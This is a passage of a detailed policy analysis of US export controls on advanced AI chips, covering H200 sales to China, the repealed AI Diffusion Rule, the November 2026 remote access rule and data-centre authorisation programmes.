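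The last of these conditions is the most ambitious and probably the hardest to enforce. A US laboratory can measure a chip, but BIS is far less able to find out who logs in to a data centre in Inner Mongolia or where model weights have gone. For that, it depends largely on what the buyer tells the exporter.

The rule covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence if a Chinese company wants the same chip for a data centre in Malaysia, or if the chip would ship to China directly from a factory in Taiwan.

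### How the government collects the 25 per cent

The requirement to ship from the United States also makes the payment possible. The 25 per cent charge is not in the BIS rule. Trump imposed it the day before the rule took effect, as an import tariff on a narrow class of chips that includes the H200. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States for testing, pays the tariff at the border, and then exports them to China. Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt. Importers can normally reclaim most of a duty when they re-export the goods, so the scheme raises money only if the government withholds that refund, as it generally does for tariffs of this type.

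This detour is a response to two legal problems with the 15 per cent arrangement. The first is that the Constitution forbids Congress to lay any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state, a ban the Supreme Court has enforced strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge of 0.125 per cent of the value of exports. The court said the government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match the service, and this one depended on the value of the cargo. A 15 per cent share of revenue has the same defect and is far larger. The second problem is that ECRA bans fees in connection with licence applications.

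The administration never gave a full legal defence of the 15 per cent share. In August 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Commerce Department was still working out its legality and mechanics. Nvidia agreed to pay, but this was hardly voluntary, because the government had made the payment a condition of the licence. A defender could still argue that nobody forced Nvidia to sell chips in China, and that a share of later revenue is not a fee for handling an application.

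The 25 per cent tariff has a better legal basis. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court read that power broadly in 1976, when it upheld fees on imported oil. The government can also argue that the tariff is not a licence fee, since it is due whether or not BIS grants a licence.

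Critics can reply that the tariff amounts to an export tax, because it applies to chips imported only for re-export and exempts those that stay in the country. It is also hard to see how a chip threatens American security by passing through an American laboratory for a few days on its way to China. A court might find these arguments persuasive, but someone would have to sue. Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff because it pays the tariff, but it lobbied for the arrangement and has had little reason to challenge it. Members of Congress and rival firms would struggle to show the direct injury that federal courts require.

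There is also a policy objection, which applies however the government collects the money. Under ECRA, BIS is supposed to ask whether a sale would harm national security. A payment to the Treasury does not make a dangerous sale safer, and taking 25 per cent of a harmless one just makes American chips more expensive than Chinese ones. The strongest reply is that many sales fall between these two cases, and that a charge limits them while raising public revenue.

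### Beijing's response

The debate in Washington mostly assumed that China would buy whatever it could get. Chinese companies wanted to, but their government had other plans.

At the end of July 2025, two weeks after the H20 reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any means of remote control. Over the following weeks, Chinese officials pressed companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September they told large firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. When the H200 rule came out in January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let the H200 in.

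Beijing later relaxed this ban without lifting it. ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August under Chinese import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), so both governments were now reviewing sales case by case. China required the companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so a company could store chips there without breaking either government's terms. However, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* noted that Hong Kong cannot supply the electricity to run them.

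By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to the Reuters report carried as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The same report suggests that Beijing was trying to import only what China could not yet make. In July officials had reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. Officials wanted companies to buy Chinese chips for running models, where those chips compete better.

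Chinese companies would clearly have bought more. AsiaOne reported that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on mainland China's unofficial market by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that the export rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

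Trump and Xi met again in 2026, but their meetings seem to have changed little for chips. BIS kept the January rule, and Beijing was still holding back large imports in November. Diplomacy affected the Entity List more visibly. According to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), another Reuters report, the Commerce Department had held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip and complained that BIS had listed no Chinese company since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than a decade.

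### How many chips China was licensed to buy, and how many arrived

The government normally keeps licence data confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish some of it. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the act's history. The table compares the licence figures with the deliveries Reuters reported.

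| Stage | Number of chips | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to export, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million (Nvidia and AMD) | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| BIS approved in the same period | About 880,000 (Nvidia and AMD) | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s | AsiaOne |
| Reached several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 H200s each | AsiaOne |

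BIS approved about a quarter of what the companies asked for, though some of the remaining applications may still have been pending in May rather than refused. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These make up less than a third of the total, so other buyers must have received licences for about 600,000. BIS kept approving buyers after May, including a unit of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment.

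All four companies just named are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Selling to them doesn't necessarily breach the rule's ban on military customers, because the EAR has its own definition of a "military end user", which a company on the list may not meet. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Even so, one department was licensing sales to companies that another suspected of helping the Chinese military, which suggests that customer screening under the rule is looser than its text implies.

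Far fewer chips arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) notes that he was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Shipments then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If Nvidia charged $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, that is about 70,000 to 100,000 chips.

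This is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would have cost at least $15 billion at those prices. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the two anonymous sources behind the Hong Kong figure may be wrong. The number of chips on the mainland is less uncertain. If several companies had about 10,000 each and intermediaries brought in small quantities, the total by November was probably in the tens of thousands, less than a tenth of what BIS had approved.

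There is no comparable public count of licences for the H20. Nvidia sold the chip freely until April 2025, and the $50 million of H20 sales that autumn would have amounted to only a few thousand chips.

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter. The licensing policy was still in force in December, but Nvidia, its main user, had stopped using it.

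### The argument over dependence

Supporters of chip sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another company's chips takes months of work. Few Chinese developers will do that work as long as they can buy Nvidia chips. If sales are blocked, they have to make Huawei's chips work, and each one who does so improves Huawei's software for the next. Huawei also gets a protected home market, with revenue to spend on better chips that it can later sell abroad, while American companies lose money that they would have spent on research. Huang has made this case for years. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). On this view, the H200 is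 a good chip to sell because it is attractive enough to keep customers but a generation behind what American companies can use.

Opponents argue that the best models need enormous amounts of computing power, which China lacks. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Opponents say every H200 that reaches a Chinese laboratory eases that shortage, and the laboratory can use it for anything, including military work. In their view, Chinese dependence on American chips gives the United States leverage only if it is willing to cut China off later, and by then China will already have the chips and the models trained on them.

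The dispute is largely about whether an American chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to China's total. If Huawei could make many more chips but lacked customers, Nvidia's sales would take business away from it and slow it down. If Huawei already sells everything its suppliers can produce, imports add to the total. The tripling of H200 server prices suggests that they do, because buyers with a good domestic alternative would not pay so much. Beijing's decision to keep 600,000 useful chips out of the country is some evidence that imports replace Chinese chips, since officials would be unlikely to do this unless they thought imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers.

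But Beijing's policy also makes the dependence strategy much less likely to work. The strategy requires Chinese companies to buy American chips for most purposes, which would delay their switch to Chinese ones. China is instead letting in small numbers for training, where it most needs them, and reserving the larger and growing business of running models for its own chipmakers. If it can keep this up, it will get some of the computing power and avoid most of the dependence.

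The argument about research money is also weaker than it looks. For several years Nvidia has been able to sell nearly every advanced chip it could get made, so chips it couldn't sell in China often went to other buyers. The supply conditions in the January rule more or less reflect this, since they exist because American customers might otherwise have to wait. The argument is stronger for products with no other buyers, as the H20 write-off showed.

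The evidence so far favours opponents of H200 sales, though less strongly than they sometimes suggest, because so few of the chips have arrived. The case for selling is stronger for weaker chips that China can already make in quantity. The controls' effect on China's overall computing power is a separate and harder question.

### Bills in Congress

Many members of both parties have disliked the sales, and they have tried two main ways of limiting them.

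The GAIN AI Act, proposed by the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against the measure, arguing that the company did not keep American customers waiting to serve foreign ones, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that December. The H200 rule, a month later, contained a similar promise to put American buyers first, but BIS can waive or rewrite its own rule at any time, which it could not do with a statute.

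Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) would give Congress a say over individual sales, much as it has over exports of major weapons. His committee approved it in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Accounts differ on whether a licence would need Congress's approval or Congress could only block it. The Congressional Research Service describes a requirement for approval, which would let Congress stop a sale by doing nothing. Press reports at the time of the vote described a 30-day period in which Congress could block a licence. To do that, Congress would have to pass a resolution that the president could veto, so it would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted.

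Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters would then have to introduce them again.

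## Which countries need a licence

Limits on chip sales to China matter less if Chinese companies can get the same chips elsewhere. The October 2022 rule covered exports to China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai or Singapore could still order A100s for delivery there without a US licence, unless the seller knew that the chips were going on to China. A local dealer could also buy chips and illegally resell them to Chinese customers, and BIS had no chance to review the deal beforehand.

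BIS has since extended the licence requirement to several dozen countries and then to the whole world, before cutting it back to a list slightly longer than the first.

### The 2023 list

In October 2023 BIS extended the chip controls to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which added more than 40 countries. D:1 contains countries that BIS treats as national security concerns, such as Kazakhstan and, at the time, Vietnam. D:4 lists countries of concern for missile proliferation and included most of the Gulf states. D:5 is the arms embargo list. BIS exempted any country that was also in Group A:5 or A:6, its lists of trusted partners, so Israel needed no licence despite being in D:4. According to Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*, BIS picked the additional countries because of potential national security risks and the potential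 for diversion, meaning the resale or transfer of chips to someone who could not have bought them directly.

To cover foreign subsidiaries, BIS also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore now needed a licence, even though Singapore was on none of the three lists.

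A Singaporean dealer with no Chinese parent company still did not need a licence. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were also not on the lists of countries that required one, and all three were building data centres quickly.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's three groups

A week before it left office, the Biden administration required a licence worldwide for its most tightly controlled chips, those under 3A090.a, and for computers containing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set this requirement in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. BIS used exceptions and review policies to treat three groups of countries very differently.

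| Group | Members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured partners | In the EU, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden; elsewhere, the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, once the buyer signs a certificate |
| Middle group | Every country not in the other two groups | Presumption of approval up to a national ceiling, refusal above it, and no licence for small orders |
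| Barred group | Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of countries under the ceiling at about 120.

BIS gave two criteria for the favoured group. The government had to have measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further the common interests of the United States and its allies. BIS did not publish scores or explain individual choices, so a country in the middle group could not easily tell which criterion it had failed.

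A buyer qualified for the favoured terms only if its location, its headquarters and its ultimate parent's headquarters were all in favoured countries, so shipments to an Indian company's data centre in Frankfurt would have needed a licence. The buyer also had to promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside these countries, or to rent such companies enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. One certificate covered all future shipments, and the exporter had to send it to BIS only for buyers receiving a total of 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

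### The ceiling and the small-order exemption in H100s

BIS set the middle group's limits as the combined TPP of all the chips. Dividing each limit by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives the number of H100s it allowed, so the national ceiling of 790,000,000 allowed about 49,900. The last column gives the same calculation for Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s |
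|---|---|---|---|
| National ceiling for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| Ceiling with the maximum increase | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 750 |

A ceiling of about 50,000 H100s for three years was low by the standards of the largest AI developers. Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 H100s at a single site in Memphis in 2024. The ceiling was also the same for every country, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allowance as Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000.

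A government could get its country's ceiling raised by up to 100 per cent if it gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. BIS could also approve individual data-centre companies, whose chips did not count against the ceiling.

BIS planned to count chips as it licensed them, starting from the day the rule took effect, and to publish the running totals. Each application had to include a firm purchase order, and a licence normally lasted one year, which would have made it harder for companies to reserve part of a country's allowance for chips they might never buy. Broken, lost or resold chips would no longer count towards the total. The rule described the ceiling as a cumulative limit on chips installed through 2027, but elsewhere said that BIS would total the licences issued "in a given calendar year". BIS seems to have intended a cumulative limit, because it gave a single figure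 for all three years.

Under the exemption for small orders, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, counting shipments from all sellers together. The seller had to ship directly to the company that would own the chips, without using a distributor, and send BIS the buyer's statement that it was still under the limit. Companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries could not use the exemption.

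These orders did not count towards the national ceiling, because BIS counted only licensed chips. Thirty buyers in one country, each taking 1,700 H100s, could therefore import 51,000 in one year, more than the country's three-year ceiling. BIS accepted this because 1,700 chips are far too few to train the most advanced models. The exemption did little to weaken the limits on very large clusters in middle-group countries, but it left much more room for smuggling, since smugglers can collect chips from many small buyers and combine them after they cross the border.

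### Why the Biden administration wanted a worldwide rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had justified its earlier controls by the harm the Chinese military could do with even a few advanced chips. For the Diffusion Rule, it argued instead that developers need thousands of chips in one cluster to train the most capable models, so a government that controls where large clusters go also has considerable control over where those models are developed. BIS feared that such models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It wanted the clusters in places where theft and diversion were least likely.

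BIS cited public reports of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in "a range of uncontrolled destinations". Adding more countries to the list would not have solved this, because buyers could move to another country each time. With a worldwide requirement, BIS would not have to guess where they would go next. The government would also learn where chips were and who was using them, which BIS valued even when it expected to approve the sale.

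BIS also hoped that letting the largest clusters and the weights of the most advanced models spread in stages would give it time to learn what each generation could do and develop safeguards before the technology was widely available.

BIS acknowledged that restricting chips too heavily would also do harm, because foreign companies might find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and American developers would need data centres abroad to serve customers and keep their lead. The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet. A hospital in Brazil or a software company in Poland could use the best American models through a website or an application programming interface (a connection between programs) without owning any controlled chips.

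### Objections from chipmakers and allies

American technology companies reacted angrily. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and accused the outgoing administration of drafting it in secret. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, complained that BIS had rushed out a major change days before a new president took office, without properly consulting the industry. In its formal comments that April, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted that export controls are an important tool for national security, but argued that a country that was refused American chips would buy from someone else, and that American companies might never win the business back.

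China was the obvious alternative supplier, but it had few chips to export in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. Defenders of the rule could therefore argue that a middle-group country that reached its ceiling had no other supplier. The chipmakers had a better argument about the following years, because the ceilings ran to the end of 2027 and data-centre companies choose suppliers long in advance. A government that expects Washington to limit its supply of chips also has a reason to help a competitor, even one whose current products are worse.

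In the European Union, ten member states were on the favoured list and 17 were not. The European Commission expressed concern, arguing that European purchases of American chips were an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland's government also protested. The split was awkward for a single market in which goods are supposed to move freely. A German company could buy any number of H100s but a Polish one could not, although both countries are in NATO and apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports.

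BIS's two general criteria do not explain why Spain was in the favoured group and Poland and Portugal were not. Defenders could reply that national authorities enforce the EU regulation, and some do it better than others. Uneven enforcement might justify leaving out a particular country, but BIS never made that case in public.

India and Switzerland had a similar complaint. Both were in Group A:5, the list of trusted partners that BIS uses for other sensitive exports. India had joined only in 2018, after years of asking for better access to American technology, and the Diffusion Rule placed it below some other members of the group. The Swiss government raised its classification with Washington.

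The ceiling would have constrained India more than Switzerland. Switzerland's largest research supercomputer, Alps, has a little over 10,000 chips of the H100 generation, so the ceiling left room for more than four new machines of the same size. In India, Reliance Industries was reportedly considering a three-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat, whereas 50,000 H100s use roughly 70 megawatts, including cooling. Reliance would have had to obtain company approval or build without most of the chips.

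These examples support the defenders' main reply, that the ceiling would affect very few buyers. Most middle-group countries had no plans for anything near 50,000 advanced chips, their universities and ordinary businesses could use the small-order exemption, and American cloud companies could apply to build there. A government that wanted more chips could negotiate for them, which some defenders saw as an advantage because the United States would get security commitments in return. But the ceiling could still offend governments, and Poland and Switzerland probably minded being ranked below their neighbours more than the limit itself.

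Some supporters thought the rule was too loose. Anthropic backed it in April 2025 but asked the government to lower the small-order limit, because smugglers could exploit it. It also wanted to make it easier for middle-group countries with good data-centre security to get more chips through agreements between governments. Both proposals seem sensible, since together they would have eased controls on the countries that caused least concern and tightened them on the transactions that caused most concern.

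### Non-enforcement and repeal

The second Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. BIS said it would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of repeal and a replacement.

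The formal notice took 18 months. Until then, the Diffusion Rule stayed in the published regulations, because an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. The rule required a licence, with some exceptions, to ship an H100 to France or Malaysia, but BIS had announced that it would not enforce that requirement. The rule had also replaced the 2023 country list for the most powerful chips, so it was unclear from the regulations what now applied to the Gulf states. In practice, exporters kept applying for licences for the Gulf and shipping to Malaysia without them.

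Companies faced some legal risk in doing this, because the government generally has five years to bring a case over an export violation, and a later administration might not feel bound by a promise of non-enforcement. It was also unclear whether a company could rely on parts of the rule that helped it, such as the new licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster adds that some provisions had written older BIS guidance into the regulations, and nobody could be sure whether those provisions were still valid.

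The administration worked on at least two replacements that it did not issue. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported a draft that would have repealed the Diffusion Rule and required licences for exports to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia responded within days by requiring a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. In early 2026 the press described a broader draft under which nearly all exports of advanced chips would again need permission, and governments seeking very large quantities might have to promise investment in the United States. This draft would have restored much of the Diffusion Rule's reach, but with separate deals instead of fixed ceilings. The Commerce Department withdrew it from White House review in March.

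The repeal finally came in the remote access rule, which BIS released on 16 November 2026 and put into force three days later. The rule is 132 pages long (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS took no comments beforehand, but companies may comment until mid-January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) treats the repeal as the formal completion of the May 2025 guidance.

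BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the national ceilings, several of the licence exceptions and the control on model weights. This confirmed that an ordinary local buyer in most of the former middle group, including India, Switzerland and Poland, needs no licence, which had been true in practice since May 2025.

### What survived the repeal

BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which now covers foreign-made chips wherever they are sent. Before 2025 it covered them only if they were going to countries in the D groups or to companies headquartered in some of those countries.

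US export law covers advanced chips made and sold abroad, but not every sale needs a licence. A German university can buy a chip made in Taiwan without one because Germany is not on a list of countries that require it. US law still applies if the university later sells the chip to a buyer in China. This worldwide reach also makes new country lists effective. Most of the chips that Malaysia buys come from factories in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. Under the older version of the rule, BIS could have required licences for Malaysia but would have had no authority over many of those shipments.

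The other surviving provision is a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. Chips often cross several borders before anyone uses them, because one company makes the silicon, another packages it and a third builds it into servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's exception lets private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them, provided that they keep records of what enters and leaves and that the finished products are not for customers in those countries. They may not use the chips to train AI models. The exception matters more now that Malaysia, which packages and tests roughly an eighth of the world's chips, is on the licence list.

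### The five countries added in November 2026

The remote access rule restored the 2023 list and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The table shows how the licence requirement for an H100-class chip has changed for a local buyer with no Chinese parent company.

| Buyer's country | From November 2023 | Diffusion Rule, never enforced | From November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No licence | No licence, with certificate | No licence |
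| India, Poland, Switzerland | No licence | Licence, up to the ceiling | No licence |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | No licence | Licence, up to the ceiling | Licence |
| Countries in D:1 or D:4 but not D:5, A:5 or A:6 | Licence | Licence, up to the ceiling | Licence |

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it added the five countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the measure as an attempt to close a loophole used by Chinese firms. Four of the five are in Southeast Asia, including Singapore, a centre for trade, finance and computing. In the year to January 2025 Nvidia billed about 18 per cent of its sales to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2 per cent there. Most of the difference was probably ordinary business by multinational companies with purchasing offices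 in Singapore, but billing through Singapore made the final destination of chips harder for outsiders to trace.

The reason for Brazil's place on the list is less obvious. TikTok, which ByteDance founded, has announced a very large data centre in the country's north-east, and this may have drawn Washington's attention.

The licence requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft can therefore ship H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian, British or Japanese company building one next door needs a licence. The security argument for this exemption is that American companies have a lot to lose and American courts can easily reach them. The exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage over local competitors, who must wait for BIS to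 decide and may lose customers in the meantime. American ownership does not stop Chinese customers from renting the chips, so BIS has a separate control on data centres to address this.

When the designer of an advanced chip is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips, the new rule also leaves contract manufacturers fewer ways to overcome the presumption that the chip falls under 3A090.a. A start-up in Singapore could therefore find it harder to have its design made in Taiwan, even if the chip is not powerful enough to belong in that category.

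The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. That formula leaves out the Defense and Energy departments, which take part in decisions on individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that it would watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Possible consequences include:

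- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system;
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign people and companies involved.

Import restrictions are the most unusual item because ECRA covers exports, so the US government would have to impose them under another law. They would also hurt a country like Thailand, which sells far more to the United States than it buys in AI chips. The warning does not define toleration, so a foreign government cannot know how many inspections or prosecutions would be enough.

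These powers are meant to address the risk that buyers who cannot get chips in Malaysia will try the Philippines or India instead. The Diffusion Rule covered the whole world, so a limit would already have been in place, whereas BIS now has to notice the shift and respond. However, the short list spares more than 100 countries a licensing system that most of them gave Washington little reason to impose. That seems the better approach if BIS reacts quickly, but the final rule came 16 months after the first reported draft on Malaysia and Thailand, which suggests it may not.

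Disagreements within the administration may have contributed to the delay. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Neither normally drafts export regulations. (US agencies have called AI "Super Intelligence" since an executive order introduced the term.) A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with Beijing.

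### Responses in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore responded cautiously. In a joint statement reported in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), two ministries said they were studying the details. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who said that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' laws. The government also said it was discussing the measure with US authorities, but it did not publicly accept the claim that the country posed an unusual risk.

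Malaysia has more to lose from a slowdown in data centre construction. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021 and cites analysts who expect closer scrutiny of AI chips to slow the sector. The government told data centres to comply with the US rules. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for clearer guidance and support for companies that now have to deal with the licensing system.

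On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). BIS has already excused American buyers from the licence requirement, so his acceptance concedes little, and the limits he rejected are the part of the rule that matters. Whoever ships the chips must still get any required licence, whether or not Malaysia agrees. But BIS needs Malaysia's help to inspect buildings and trace missing servers, and a government that objects to the rule can be slow to give it.

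## Approving individual buyers and negotiating national deals

Under a country list, every buyer in a country faces the same licensing rule. A Saudi bank that wants a few hundred chips for its own use needs a licence, and so does a Saudi dealer who plans to resell them to China. A company building large data centres may have to apply repeatedly as it expands.

The Biden administration tried to separate careful buyers from risky ones by writing security standards and inviting companies to meet them. The second Trump administration has mostly struck agreements with governments and then approved the companies those governments back. The Gulf states mattered most under both administrations because they had money, energy and large plans for AI, and because most of them had needed licences since October 2023.

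### The Data Center Validated End User programme

A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so exporters can ship to it without a separate licence for each order. BIS already ran such a programme for companies in China and India. In October 2024 it added one for data centres in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo.

Under the rule published in the Federal Register (2024), either the data-centre company or its supplier could apply. The applicant had to name its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it, and disclose any business ties to organisations on US restricted lists. It also had to describe:

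- the physical protection of each site, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in;
- a cybersecurity plan that followed US government standards, with logs of activity and a procedure for reporting incidents;
- its personnel security and its training in export control law;
- its suppliers, to show that no equipment came from prohibited vendors;
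- how much computing power each intended use required.

The last item gave BIS a way to spot an implausible order. An example would be if a hospital group asked for enough chips to train one of the world's largest models.

Even this standards-based programme involved some diplomacy, because the company's government had to give the United States assurances about the safe use of the technology. According to BIS, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decided on applications and could attach conditions. For example, it could require the company to keep out anyone working for a country of concern, or limit how much computing power the company rented to such a country.

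Approval covered only named sites. Every six months the company had to report which chips it held, how it was using them and who its customers were. It also had to let American officials inspect its records on site. BIS could suspend or revoke the approval at any time.

BIS expected only ten applications. It publishes the names of approved data centres in the EAR, but does not appear to have published any.

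### Universal and national authorisations

Three months later, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS split the programme in two and set more specific security requirements. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes standards equivalent to those of FedRAMP, which vets cloud services for US federal agencies.

A universal authorisation was for companies from the United States and the favoured partner countries. With one approval, a company could build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. In return, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) limited where the company could put its controlled chips:

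- at least 75 per cent had to be in the United States and the favoured countries;
- no more than 7 per cent could be in any one other country;
- an American company had to keep at least 50 per cent in the United States.

Under the rule, an American cloud company with a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 at home and another 250,000 at home or in favoured countries. It could have placed the remaining 250,000 elsewhere, but with at most 70,000 in each country, it would have needed at least four countries. Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. Because the limits were percentages, they also favoured the largest companies. A firm with 100,000 chips could put only 7,000 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

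Companies from any country not under an arms embargo could receive national authorisations, each covering specified locations. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, the limit for one company in one country was 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to just over 5 billion by 2027. These limits equal about 40,000 and 320,000 H100s, and the 2027 limit is more than six times the ceiling for all of a country's ordinary licensed buyers together. BIS was therefore willing to allow very large clusters in the middle group of countries if it had vetted the owner.

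Companies had little chance to use either authorisation before the second Trump administration abandoned the rule, and neither appears to have survived the formal repeal.

### The May 2025 agreements and the first licences

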